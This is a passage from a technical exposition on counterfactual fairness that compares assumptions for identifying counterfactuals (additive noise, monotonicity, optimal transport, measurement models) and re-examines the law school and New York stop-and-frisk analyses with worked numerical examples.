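The additive noise assumption can be tested because it requires the two groups' distributions to have the same shape. In the example, the variances are 100 and 144. If the true variances were equal, samples of 200 people per group would show a difference this large only about 1% of the time, so a modest dataset is enough to reject the model.

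Passing the test would prove much less. If both groups had a standard deviation of 10, the additive model would fit and give 166, but a model that reverses the ranking would fit just as well and give 146.

Whether an additive model fits also depends on the scale of measurement. In our example, keeping ranks turns a score of x into 1.2x − 24, which increases its distance from 120 by a fifth. For people who score above 120, log(X − 120) therefore follows an additive model, even though X does not. The post-nonlinear model, X = h(g(A) + U) with h invertible, allows for such changes of scale. The location-scale model, X = l(A) + s(A)U with s positive, allows the groups to differ in spread as well as in mean. It fits the example exactly, with U = 1 for our person and a counterfactual score of 168.

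### A single noise term that preserves ranks

We can still get 168 without assuming these particular formulas. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) prove in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* that the data identify the counterfactual if X has a single noise term U that is independent of X's causes, and X either always rises or always falls as U increases.

The proof follows the three steps of a counterfactual calculation. A score of 160 is at the 84th percentile of group 0. If X rises with U, the abduction step places the person at the 84th percentile of U, whatever the distribution of U. Because U has the same distribution in both groups, this is still the 84th percentile after the action step. The prediction step then gives the 84th percentile of group 1, which is 168. If X falls with U, the person is at the 16th percentile of U, and the answer is again 168.

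The theorem therefore identifies the counterfactual but not U. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) illustrates this with the equations X = A + U and X = A + 1 − U, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. Someone with A = 0 and X = 0.8 has a U of 0.8 under the first equation and 0.2 under the second, but both give a counterfactual X of 1.8 for A = 1. A third model, with X = U in group 0 and X = 2 − U in group 1, fits the same data but gives 1.2. The theorem does not apply to this model because X increases with U in group 0 and decreases with U in group 1.

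For continuous scores, data on A and X cannot refute this assumption, because an equation based on people's ranks within their group fits any pair of score distributions. The data also cannot show whether U and A are independent, because group differences in U and effects of A produce the same records.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues allow discrete variables, but if a mechanism strictly rises with U and produces a yes-or-no outcome, U can have only two values. If U is also independent of A, both groups must have the same rate of positive outcomes. Berkeley's admission rates for men and women differed in 1973, so such a mechanism could not have produced those decisions. The theorem is therefore of little use for admissions, arrests or loan defaults unless an analyst assumes a continuous score behind the outcome.

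#### Whether people would keep their rank

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues argue that preserving ranks matters for fairness because it prevents people from overtaking one another when we change their group. This is a reason to want a predictor that preserves ranks, but it isn't evidence that race or sex affects people in this way. The researchers also compare the assumption to one in epidemiology, that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone. The comparison is loose because a group change that preserves ranks can still help some people and harm others. In our example, it raises a score of 160 by 8 points and lowers a score of 110 by 2, helping almost everyone and harming a few.

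The assumption of a single noise term may be more doubtful than the assumption about direction. Suppose scores depend on two independent, standard normal factors, knowledge K and familiarity with the test format W. Let the score be 150 + 6K + 8W in group 0 and 156 + 12K in group 1, perhaps because everyone in group 1 gets the same coaching in the format. These equations reproduce both distributions. People in group 0 who score 160 can have very different amounts of knowledge, and their counterfactual scores have a mean of 163.2 and a standard deviation of 9.6. More knowledge never lowers anyone's score in this model, yet people do not keep their ranks when their group changes.

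### Invertible mechanisms

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues call a mechanism bijective if, when the causes are held fixed, each value of U corresponds to exactly one value of X and vice versa. Abduction then yields a single value of U instead of a posterior distribution. Additive, location-scale and post-nonlinear models are special cases.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that two invertible mechanisms give the same counterfactuals exactly when an invertible function that is the same for all values of the causes converts one model's latent variable U into the other's. Nasr-Esfahany and Kiciman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models*, use the same criterion. Invertibility alone does not guarantee that such a function exists, because a mechanism stays invertible if we reverse U in only one group. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues use such a reversal as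 their counterexample.

Chen and Du extend the result on ranks to records with several variables, such as school grades followed by a test score. If the analyst knows the causal order, the noise terms are independent, and each variable is monotone in its own noise term with a fixed direction, then all models that fit the data imply the same counterfactuals. The assumption about ranks now applies to each equation, so a grade keeps its rank among people with the same values of its causes, and so does the test score.

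Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, try to avoid assuming that noise moves an outcome in the same direction in every context. They are interested in robotics, where the same small disturbance can push an object in opposite directions depending on the point of contact. They replace monotonicity with the condition that every rival model that fits the data must be a relabelling that does not vary with the context. But they prove in their first theorem that, for invertible models, this condition is equivalent to exogenous isomorphism, the relation that makes models agree on all counterfactuals. An analyst who assumes the condition is therefore assuming that the models that fit the data agree on counterfactuals, which is what the analyst wants to find out. Hardly any model meets the condition without further restrictions on the rivals, because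 reversing a continuous noise term in some contexts and not in others produces a rival that fits the data and violates the condition.

In their simulations, methods that assume monotonicity had an average squared error below 0.01 when the assumption held and about 0.73 when the direction of monotonicity flipped at a threshold.

### Nonlinear independent component analysis

Relabelling becomes easier when there are several latent variables. Suppose two standardised scores, in maths and reading, are uncorrelated and normal in both groups. A model could leave the two latent variables unchanged in group 0 and rotate them by 90 degrees in group 1. The rotated pair has the same distribution, so the model fits. Under this model, someone in group 0 who scored (1, 0) would have scored (0, 1) in group 1.

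Independent component analysis is the general study of this problem. Its goal is to recover statistically independent sources from observed mixtures of them, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones. As Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues recount, the sources are identifiable under certain conditions if the mixing is linear, but Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that they are not identifiable if the mixing can be nonlinear.

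The reason is that independent sources are too easy to construct. Suppose that maths M and reading R have a correlation of 0.6. One pair of sources consists of M and the part of reading that maths does not predict, (R − 0.6M)/0.8. Another consists of R and (M − 0.6R)/0.8. In each pair, the two sources are independent and standard normal, and together they reproduce the scores exactly. A person with M = 1 and R = 0 has sources 1 and −0.75 in the first pair, but 0 and 1.25 in the second. The same construction works for other continuous distributions if we replace the unpredicted part with the person's rank in reading among people with the same maths score.

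An analyst who calls one of these sources "verbal ability" therefore needs a reason from outside the data. The failure to separate the sources is less serious for counterfactuals because, as Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues point out, computing one requires only the total contribution of the unknown sources. Mixing up the sources does no harm if the mixture is the same in every group, but independence doesn't guarantee that either.

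### Whether the protected attribute can supply the missing information

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner proved in 2019 that nonlinear sources are identifiable if we also observe an auxiliary variable that makes them conditionally independent. Drawing on that work, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that an invertible mechanism X = f(A, U) is identifiable, even in several dimensions and without monotonicity, if we observe a suitable background variable Z. U must be independent of A among people with the same Z, Z must not enter the equation for X, and the distribution of U must vary enough with Z.

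The last condition, called variability, has an exact form. If U has d dimensions, then for every u there must be d + 1 values of Z for which a certain matrix has a non-zero determinant. Each row contains the density of U at u given one value of Z, followed by the derivatives of that density. In one dimension the matrix is

$$M(u) = \begin{bmatrix} p(u \mid z_1) & p'(u \mid z_1) \\ p(u \mid z_2) & p'(u \mid z_2) \end{bmatrix}.$$

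If U is normal with variance 1 and mean z, the derivative equals (z − u) times the density, so the rows are not proportional and the condition holds. The proof uses the function that maps one model's U to another's. At every value of Z, this function must map the first model's distribution of U to the second's. If these distributions differ enough across values of Z, the function cannot vary with A.

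The protected attribute A, which the analyst already has, cannot serve as the auxiliary variable Z if U is independent of A, as counterfactual fairness usually requires. Under independence, p(u | A = 0) and p(u | A = 1) are the same function, so the two rows are identical and the determinant is zero for every u. We could let U vary with A to satisfy the condition, but we would then have to explain why the groups differ in U. If A caused the difference, U would be a descendant of A and no longer a fair input.

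A different variable, month of birth, could be used to rule out one of the two models. Suppose that children born early in the school year are more mature, that maturity is the latent variable U behind the test scores, and that month of birth is unrelated to group. In group 0, the older half of the year averages 152 and the younger half 148. If people keep their ranks, the averages in group 1 should be 158.4 for the older half and 153.6 for the younger half. If the ranking reverses, the younger half should have the higher average.

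The proof differentiates with respect to the cause, so it does not cover a protected attribute with two values. A shorter argument covers this case in one dimension. Two rival models could differ only if some smooth, invertible function other than the identity left the distribution of U unchanged at both values of Z. Such a function would also leave the ratio of the two densities unchanged, which is impossible if the ratio never takes the same value twice.

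The argument still needs an untestable assumption, because we could reverse the ranking in group 1 if we also supposed that older children there have lower U. But the assumption is now about whether children in both groups mature with age, which is much easier to defend than a claim about counterfactual ranks. The argument also requires a single invertible noise term, a condition that the example with knowledge and test format would violate.

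### Optimal transport in several dimensions

Without an auxiliary variable, an analyst needs some equivalent of keeping ranks that works for data with several dimensions. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how to generalise monotonicity this way. There is no single ranking of people by maths and reading together, let alone of images by their pixels.

Optimal transport is one candidate. It moves one distribution onto another while minimizing a total, such as the sum of squared distances between people's old and new scores. In one dimension, the plan that minimizes this sum keeps everyone's rank, and it moves our score of 160 to 168. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, proposed using such plans for counterfactual fairness as a substitute for an unknown causal model. They show that the optimal plan gives the same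 counterfactuals as certain causal models, including linear additive ones.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use transport to prove an identification theorem. They start from latent variables with a fixed reference distribution, uniform on a cube, rather than moving group 0 directly onto group 1. Each group's mechanism is the optimal transport map from the reference distribution to that group's data. Brenier's theorem shows that this map is unique and is the gradient of a convex function. Such gradients generalise increasing functions, in the sense that for any two inputs, the angle between the difference in inputs and the difference in outputs is never more than 90 degrees.

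"Dynamic" refers to an equivalent description of the map as a flow, in which each point moves along a path over time. Abduction runs the flow backwards from a person's data to U, and prediction runs it forwards with the velocities for the other group. The theorem assumes that there is no confounding, that U has as many dimensions as the data, and that the distributions have smooth enough densities on bounded convex regions. In a simulation with known answers, a neural network approximation of the map had an average error of 0.76%.

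#### What the transport theorem leaves open

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the resulting counterfactual map preserves ranks in several dimensions. Their proof measures this with a weighted inner product that changes from point to point, however, and they remark that the ordinary version needs an extra condition. A small example demonstrates why. Let U = (U₁, U₂) be uniform on the unit square, and let the maths and reading scores be

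$$(10U_1,\; U_2) \text{ in group 0}, \qquad (2U_1 + U_2,\; U_1 + U_2) \text{ in group 1}.$$

Both maps are gradients of convex functions, so each is the optimal transport map, for squared distance, from the square to its group's scores.

| Person | U | Maths and reading in group 0 | Maths and reading in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.4, 0.75) | 4 and 0.75 | 1.55 and 1.15 |
| Second | (0.5, 0.25) | 5 and 0.25 | 1.25 and 0.75 |

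The first person trails the second in maths in group 0 but would lead in group 1. The difference between them is (−1, 0.5) in group 0 and (0.3, 0.4) in group 1, and these vectors point more than 90 degrees apart. By Brenier's theorem, the optimal transport map directly from group 0 to group 1 cannot rotate a difference that far. So the two transport methods, which agree in one dimension, give different counterfactuals here.

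The example also shows that the result depends on the reference distribution. If we had used group 0's own distribution, the method would have produced the direct map. In several dimensions, changing the reference can change a person's counterfactual, and the data provide no basis for choosing one reference over another. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, however, regard the uniform reference as a choice made without loss of generality.

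The theorem shows that the counterfactual is unique if the true mechanism in each group is the optimal transport map from this reference distribution. Data can cast doubt on the technical conditions, such as bounded convex regions, but not on this premise, because an optimal transport map exists for any pair of distributions that meets those conditions. For records whose variables have a known causal order, Chen and Du's approach seems easier to defend, because each of its assumptions concerns one equation that an expert can examine. Transport is more attractive for images, because their pixels have no meaningful causal order.

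### When group and latent variables share a hidden cause

The results so far assume that no hidden factor links A with U, except where Z accounts for the link. Two further theorems allow hidden confounding.

One theorem uses an instrumental variable, which influences the cause, affects X only through the cause, and is independent of U. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that, in a single dimension, such an instrument makes the mechanism identifiable if the mechanism is also monotone in U and the instrument has at least as many values as the cause and strongly influences it. The instrument addresses confounding, but monotonicity is still needed to exclude rank reversal. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues extend the result to several dimensions by substituting their transport map, but they do so in a few sentences and don't rework the original proof, which relies on percentiles.

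The other theorem, by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, applies when A affects X only through a measured mediator. An invertible mechanism is then enough, even if it is not monotonic, provided that the distribution of U varies sufficiently across d + 1 values of A. This is the variability condition again, with A as the auxiliary variable. The theorem therefore cannot apply when U is independent of A, and with only two protected groups it covers at most one latent dimension.

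These conditions are hard to meet for race or sex. An instrument for race would have to change a person's race without affecting test scores in any other way. The theorems are more promising for other equations in the causal model, such as the one for the effect of schooling on income, where a change in school-leaving laws might serve as an instrument.

### Measurement models

All these theorems concern noise terms, each of which belongs to one variable. Analysts who want to reward knowledge need a latent construct that affects several variables at once. A measurement model treats test scores and grades as noisy indicators of such a construct:

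$$X_j = \lambda_j K + E_j, \qquad j = 1, 2, 3.$$

K is the construct, with mean 0 and variance 1. The loading λ_j measures how strongly indicator j responds to K. The errors E_j are independent of K and of each other. We first subtract each group's means and scale every indicator to variance 1.

Because only K connects the indicators, the covariance of any two is the product of their loadings. Suppose the covariances are 0.48 for the first and second indicators, 0.40 for the first and third, and 0.30 for the second and third. Then

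$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.40}{0.30} = 0.64,$$

so λ₁ = 0.8, and dividing the first two covariances by 0.8 gives λ₂ = 0.6 and λ₃ = 0.5. The data fix the loadings except for their sign, since we could flip K and all the loadings together. It takes the further assumption that knowledge raises scores in both groups to settle the sign, but few people would dispute that. With only two indicators there would be one covariance for two unknown loadings, and infinitely many pairs would fit.

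A model with three indicators can hardly be tested, because three loadings can match most sets of three positive covariances. The model fails only in extreme cases. For example, if the last covariance were 0.15, λ₁² would have to be 1.28 and the first error would have a negative variance. A fourth indicator would give six covariances for four loadings, which would allow a real test of whether one construct is enough.

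#### What the model reveals about one person

Knowing the loadings exactly is not the same as knowing anyone's K. An applicant may have only the first two indicators, for instance because the third is a grade that the applicant will earn later. If K and the errors are normal, the variance of K that remains for each applicant is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{0.64}{0.36} + \dfrac{0.36}{0.64}} \approx 0.30.$$

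So 30% of the construct's variance stays unresolved, no matter how many people the analyst used to estimate the loadings. Someone who scores one standard deviation above the group mean on both indicators has an estimated K of 0.95, but the 95% range runs from about −0.1 to 2.0. Adding the third indicator would reduce the unresolved share only to 27%. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, warn more generally that latent variables may not be identifiable even when the data include noisy proxies for them, in which case estimates can remain biased.

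#### Independence from the protected attribute

Subtracting the group means also removed any group difference in K, and that difference cannot be recovered from the data. Suppose group 1 scores lower than group 0 on the three indicators, by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25 on average. One explanation is that belonging to group 1 lowers K by 0.5, since multiplying the loadings by 0.5 gives these gaps. Another is that K has the same distribution in both groups and A lowers each indicator directly, for example through biased marking. The two models imply the same means and covariances in each group, so no sample could distinguish them.

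The independence of K and A is thus assumed, not inferred from the data. The data can rule out some alternatives. If the gaps were 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, they would not be proportional to the loadings, so A could not be acting through K alone. An analyst could also calculate the group difference in K by adding the assumption that A has no direct effect on one of the indicators. If that were the first indicator, which has a loading of 0.8, a gap of 0.40 would imply a difference in K of 0.40/0.8 = 0.5.

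The counterfactual is the same whether A lowers K or lowers the indicators directly. Either way, changing a person's group while holding everything else about them fixed moves the three scores by the same amounts, and the fair input is how far the person's K lies from the group mean. But the interpretation changes if A lowers knowledge, because the predictor then rewards knowledge relative to one's group, and an analyst would be wrong to describe it as rewarding knowledge itself.

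A third possible explanation is that the groups differ in K because of a historical factor that is correlated with group but not caused by it, such as the region where grandparents lived. If A had no effect on K or the indicators, changing a person's group would leave all three scores unchanged, and a predictor based on the raw scores would already be counterfactually fair.

### Assumptions and tests

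The table assumes that U is independent of A unless it mentions an auxiliary variable, an instrument or a mediator.

| Assumption | What it identifies | What data can refute | What data cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | U up to a constant, and the counterfactual | Different shapes or spreads in the two groups | That the same noise applies in both groups |
| One noise term, monotone in the same direction | The counterfactual, and each person's rank in U | Nothing for continuous outcomes; unequal rates for yes-or-no outcomes | That people keep their rank |
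| Invertible mechanism alone | Neither U nor the counterfactual | Almost nothing for continuous outcomes | Whether ranks reverse between groups |
| Invertible mechanism with an auxiliary variable | The counterfactual, in any number of dimensions | Patterns across the auxiliary variable that no invertible mechanism could produce | That the auxiliary variable relates to U in the same way in both groups |
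| Monotone mechanism with an instrument | The counterfactual despite confounding, in one dimension | A weak instrument, and some invalid ones | That people keep their rank, and that the instrument has no other route to X |
| Invertible mechanism with a mediator | The counterfactual despite confounding, if U varies with A | A mediator that A does not influence | That A has no direct effect |
| Cheapest transport from a fixed reference | A unique counterfactual in several dimensions | Technical conditions on the densities | That the real mechanism is the cheapest map, and the choice of reference |
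| One construct with three indicators | The loadings up to sign, but not each person's construct | Covariances that imply negative variances | Independence of the construct from A |
| Independent sources with nonlinear mixing | Nothing without auxiliary information | Almost nothing | Which set of independent sources is real |

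## Estimating students' knowledge from law school records

To build a predictor from real records, an analyst must choose one causal model and estimate its latent variables. In 2017, Kusner and colleagues did this with a survey of American law students that has since become a common test case for counterfactual fairness.

### The records and the two models

The Law School Admission Council surveyed students at 163 US law schools. The data cover 21,790 students and include their race, sex, entrance test score (LSAT), grade average before law school and first-year average. A school wants to predict an applicant's first-year average without letting race or sex influence the prediction. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex affect the test score and both grade averages, so a Level 1 predictor has no observed variable it can use.

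Their Level 2 model explains the scores by a latent construct K, the student's knowledge. Let G be prior grades, L the entrance score, F the first-year average, R race and S sex. The model is

$$\begin{aligned}
K &\sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1),\\
G &\sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha_G + \beta_G K + \gamma_G R + \delta_G S,\; \sigma_G),\\
L &\sim \text{Poisson}\big(e^{\alpha_L + \beta_L K + \gamma_L R + \delta_L S}\big),\\
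F &\sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_F K + \gamma_F R + \delta_F S,\; 1).
\end{aligned}$$

The weights β, γ and δ measure how strongly knowledge, race and sex affect each score. The Poisson distribution is a standard choice for counts, and its variance equals its mean. K has the same distribution for everyone, so all group differences in scores in the model come from direct effects of race and sex. Kusner and colleagues estimated K with Stan, a program that draws samples from posterior distributions. For a new applicant, the estimate uses only prior grades, the entrance score, race and sex.

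The Level 3 alternative does without K and gives each score its own noise term:

$$\begin{aligned}
G &= \alpha_G + \gamma_G R + \delta_G S + \epsilon_G,\\
L &= \alpha_L + \gamma_L R + \delta_L S + \epsilon_L,\\
F &= \alpha_F + \gamma_F R + \delta_F S + \epsilon_F.
\end{aligned}$$

The model's noise terms may be correlated, but they are assumed to be independent of race and sex. To estimate them, Kusner and colleagues regressed G and L on race and sex and kept the residuals, the part of each score that the regression doesn't explain. They then predicted F from the two residuals.

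### The cost in accuracy

Rosenblatt and Witter repeated the exercise in their 2023 paper on demographic parity. Kim and Kim (2025) also repeated it in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, using the Level 2 model from the 2017 paper as a baseline for other datasets. The table gives the root mean squared error of each predictor, which is roughly the size of a typical error in the standardised first-year average. The last column is for linear regression.

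| Inputs to the predictor | Kusner and colleagues | Rosenblatt and Witter | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, race and sex | 0.873 | 0.881 | 0.85 |
| Both scores only | 0.894 | 0.933 | 0.86 |
| Knowledge K | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.90 |
| Residuals of both scores | 0.918 | 0.908 | not tried |

If the last step is ordinary least squares, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem implies that the two residuals get the same weights as G and L do in the regression on all four variables. The residual predictor is then less accurate than the full one only because it ignores differences between the groups' average grades. In the 2017 results, the squared error is 0.843 for the residual predictor and 0.762 for the full one, so those differences account for about 0.08 of the variance in first-year averages.

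K predicts grades slightly less accurately than the residuals do, in both the 2017 results and the 2023 re-analysis. K combines two scores into one number, weighted by how well each indicates a common cause, and those weights may not be the ones that best predict grades.

### Checking fairness on simulated students

To check fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed the Level 2 model was true. They fitted its weights to the real records and used it to simulate students, once with their actual race and sex and once with a different race or sex. They then fitted the two baseline regressions to both sets of students and compared the distributions of the predictions.

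The distributions differed for every change of race, though less for the regression without race and sex than for the one on all four variables. They barely differed for a change of sex. Kusner and colleagues attribute the small difference for sex to the fitted weights, which are 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women in the equation for prior grades, and 1.1 for both in the equation for entrance scores.

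A gap between the distributions shows that a predictor is unfair under the model, but overlapping distributions would not have shown that it was fair, because reversing ranks also leaves the distributions unchanged.

Kusner and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method was bound to do well on data simulated from a model that meets its assumptions. They reply that machine learning researchers typically evaluate causal methods this way, and that they wanted to see how the algorithm behaves with finite samples when the assumptions hold. They treat checking the causal model as a separate step with its own extensive literature, and leave robustness to later work.

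This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a demonstration, but it means that the experiment provides no evidence about K. The separate check would also have been worth doing. The equation for F fixes the variance of the noise at 1, so under the model no predictor could achieve an error below 1, whatever information about the students it used. The regression on all four variables achieved an error of 0.873 on the real records, so the simulated first-year averages are noisier than the real ones. Estimating the variance would fix this problem, but a flaw in an assumption about race would be much harder to spot.

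### Whether the estimates are independent of race and sex

Both models assume that their latent variables are independent of race and sex. Rosenblatt and Witter tested this on the real records with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all students by some quantity and compares the average ranks of the groups. They used four groups, defined by two categories of race and two of sex. The test statistic H is near zero when the average ranks are similar. If the quantity is independent of group, H exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the time for four groups.

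| Quantity | H | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge K | 0.347 | 0.951 |
| Residual of prior grades | 10.8 | 0.013 |
| Residual of entrance score | 84.6 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Prediction from both residuals | 69.3 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Prediction from both scores, race and sex | 829 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| The same prediction, adjusted by percentile within group | 0.035 | 0.998 |

K passes the test and both residuals fail, the entrance score residual by a wide margin. Its p-value is tiny partly because the sample is large, and the dependence, though certainly present, is small. The share of the variation in ranks that lies between groups is H divided by one less than the number of students. For the entrance score residual, this share is 0.4% if the test used all the students and about 2% if it used only a fifth of them.

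#### Why residuals can fail

Least squares sets the weights so that the residuals sum to zero within each racial category and each sex. It does not otherwise equalise the distribution of residuals across groups. Suppose three students in one group score 36, 37 and 38, and three in another score 26, 27 and 34. The group means are 37 and 29, so the residuals are −1, 0 and 1 in the first group and −3, −2 and 5 in the second. Both sets average zero, but their medians are 0 and −2, and their average ranks among all six residuals are 4 and 3. With thousands of students, the Kruskal–Wallis test would easily detect a difference like this.

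The counterfactuals are also implausible in this example. The student who scored 34 has a residual of 5 and would supposedly have scored 42 in the first group, where nobody scored more than 38.

The residuals' means can even differ between groups. If the regression has terms for race and sex but none for their combination, the residuals average zero among Black students and among men, but not necessarily among Black men, one of the four groups in the test.

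The failed test is evidence against the additive model, at least for these students. Admissions could also have made the noise terms depend on race and sex even if they were initially independent, since the data include only people who got into law school.

#### What a passed test shows

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that K is very likely to have the same median in every group. A p-value of 0.951 means that if K were independent of group, 95% of samples would show larger differences in average rank than this one did, not that the medians are very likely equal. As they acknowledge, groups can also pass the test with different distributions. For example, the test would usually miss a difference in spread between groups if K were centred on the same value in each.

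The Poisson equation makes such a difference in spread likely here. In a Poisson model, a higher expected score gives more information about K, so the model estimates K less precisely for groups with lower entrance scores and pulls their estimates closer to the average. A predictor that averages over the posterior of K is then not exactly counterfactually fair, even if the Level 2 model is true. This may explain part of a result from Kim and Kim, who measured the Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions, which is sensitive to differences in spread. The distance, which would be zero under perfect independence, was 1.034 for the regression with race and sex, 0.469 for the regression without them, and 0.129 for the Level 2 predictor.

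The more basic limitation is that K passes largely because of how the model defines it. The weights on race and sex can account for any difference in the groups' average scores, so a well-fitted model will give each group an average K near zero whether or not the groups differ in actual knowledge. As with other measurement models, we can't determine from the scores whether race affects knowledge itself or only the scores.

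The method in the last row of the table adjusts an ordinary prediction according to the student's percentile within their own group. It uses no causal model, yet it passes the test by a wider margin than K does. Passing is therefore a sign that the adjustment for group worked on average, not evidence that K is knowledge or that a student would have had the same K as a member of another race.

### How 40 Black men ranked

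Rosenblatt and Witter also drew 40 Black men at random from the data and compared how six methods ranked their predicted grades. The full regression and two methods that adjust its predictions within each group gave the same order, by design. The order changed a great deal under the three methods they call Levels 1, 2 and 3. They argue that a fair algorithm should preserve the order within each group, because people will find such an algorithm more transparent and trustworthy.

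Silva objects to how they implemented the levels. For Level 1, they used all variables except race and sex, arguing that suitable non-descendants almost never exist. Silva calls this the opposite of Level 1, which excludes everything that race and sex affect. The objection is correct, so this method's poor results are not evidence about Level 1. Silva also rejects their description of Level 3 as a compromise between the other two, and claims not to understand what their version does.

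Race and sex are constant among Black men, so each man's residual is his score minus a fixed number. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, least squares gives the residuals the same weights that the original scores get in the full regression. The residual method should therefore have ranked the 40 men exactly as the full regression did, but it did not. Rosenblatt and Witter must have calculated the residuals or fitted the regression in some other way, or stopped the fitting before it converged.

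Silva's explanation is that the methods use different information to predict an outcome that is hard to predict, so we should expect their rankings to disagree. In each of three samples of 40 Black students, Silva compared the full regression's ranking with the ranking by actual first-year averages and found little relation between them. The regression's order is therefore a poor guide to which students will do better, which weakens the case for preserving it. The explanation is plausible for K, which weights the two scores differently, but it does not account for the residuals.

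Silva has another objection to the independence tests. Rosenblatt and Witter present Level 3 as an algorithm that ostensibly satisfies counterfactual fairness but violates parity, and Silva considers such statements meaningless if the causal model is wrong. A bad model is indeed not a flaw in the definition. But the residual model came from the paper that introduced the definition, and an analyst who applied that model to these records would have got predictions that depend on race.

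### A latent variable called criminality

The supplement to the 2017 paper applies the same approach to 38,609 records of men whom police stopped in New York in 2014. Kusner and colleagues assume a latent variable, *Criminality*, that is independent of race and affects whether a man was carrying a weapon and whether the police frisked him, searched him, arrested him or used force. In their model, race also affects how the police treated him. They "do not claim that this model has a solid theoretical basis" and offer it as an illustration.

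According to the fitted model, the number of arrests would have fallen from 5,659 to 3,722 if every man had been White, and risen to 6,439 if every man had been Black Hispanic. The records allow a rough check. If *Criminality* is independent of race, as the model assumes, then making everyone White should give the whole sample the White men's arrest rate of 12.1%, or about 4,670 arrests. That is roughly 950 more than the model's figure. The same calculation with the 19.8% rate for Black Hispanic men gives about 7,640 arrests, 1,200 more than the model's figure. The published counts are therefore inconsistent with the model's assumption, perhaps because the model fits poorly or because of how the researchers converted probabilities into arrests.

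The name "criminality" is also a problem. The variable stands for whatever made the police treat men of the same race differently, which could include their neighbourhood, their clothes or the officer's mood. The name suggests that the police were responding to something about the man himself, and nothing in the records establishes that. "Knowledge" is a less inflammatory name, but the law school scores do not establish that the variable is knowledge either.

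### Later studies that take a fitted model as the truth

Researchers still score new methods against counterfactual law students generated by a fitted model. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on about 1.5 million synthetic causal mechanisms to remove the effects of a protected attribute without being given a causal graph. On the law school data, its predictions for actual and counterfactual students never differed by more than 0.05. The counterfactual students came from a graph with arrows from prior grades to the entrance score and from the entrance score to first-year grades, neither of which is in the 2017 models. Robertson and colleagues call this graph "established" in their text and "assumed" in a figure caption. They acknowledge that causal quantities are less precise when researchers infer them from real data than when they generate the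 data themselves.

The choice of graph may matter less than it seems. If the equations are linear with additive noise, adding an arrow from prior grades to the entrance score does not change anyone's counterfactual entrance score, because the total effect of race on that score is the same with or without the arrow. Studies with different graphs can therefore agree simply because they all assume additive noise.

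*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* generates its counterfactual students with a linear model fitted using LiNGAM, an algorithm that infers the direction of causation from noise that is not normally distributed. Its fairness guarantee assumes that the latent variables are independent of the protected attribute and that the records determine them exactly. The failed tests of the residuals give reason to doubt the independence assumption in linear models of these data.

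*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much can depend on the estimate of the latent variable. It defines a predictor as fair if, among students of equal ability, its predictions have the same distribution in each group. Its theory assumes that a student's record determines ability exactly, whereas the 2017 model gives only a range of likely values for K. The researchers estimated ability with both the 2017 Level 2 method and a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records into a few latent variables and reconstruct the records from those variables.

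They then scored the unfairness of three predictors relative to an ordinary regression. One of these equalises the overall distribution of predictions between Black and White students and ignores ability. Its unfairness was 0.088 times that of the ordinary regression with the 2017 estimate of ability, and 16.6 times with the autoencoder's estimate. The two figures support opposite conclusions about whether this predictor is fairer than the regression, although part of the difference arises because the regression's own score also depends on the estimate.

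The autoencoder's estimate of ability also seems to be flawed. If ability is independent of race, a predictor that uses only ability should show almost no overall gap between the groups. Its gap was 0.0015 times that of the ordinary regression with the 2017 estimate, but 0.69 times with the autoencoder's. The autoencoder's estimate therefore still contains much information about race. Generali Lince and colleagues call their own method stable in this setting, where its error was only 0.2% higher than the ordinary regression's. However, it also kept 77% of the overall gap between Black and White students, so it may have been accurate because it removed so little. They warn that bias may persist if the estimate of ability remains entangled with race, and that seems to have happened here.

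## Tests of neural networks that learn the latent variables

When Generali Lince and colleagues estimated students' ability with an autoencoder, the estimate still contained much information about race. Researchers have been trying to prevent this since about 2019. They use neural networks because a network can learn almost any shape of equation from the data, while an analyst who writes down a linear or Poisson equation may choose the wrong shape. But flexible equations leave even more models that fit the data equally well.

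### How an autoencoder computes a counterfactual

A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a person's record and outputs a probability distribution over U, usually a normal distribution with its own mean and variance for each person. The decoder takes a value drawn from this distribution, together with the protected attribute A, and tries to rebuild the record. With a fairness penalty added, training adjusts both networks to maximise

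$$\mathbb{E}_{q(u\mid x,a)}\big[\log p(x\mid a,u)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u\mid x,a)\,\|\,p(u)\big) \;-\; \lambda\, D\big(q(u\mid A=0),\,q(u\mid A=1)\big).$$

Here q is the encoder's distribution, p(x | a, u) is the decoder's, and p(u) is a fixed prior, usually the standard normal. The expectation is higher when reconstruction is more accurate, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence keeps q close to p(u). D measures how much the distribution of U differs between the groups, and λ sets the weight of D.

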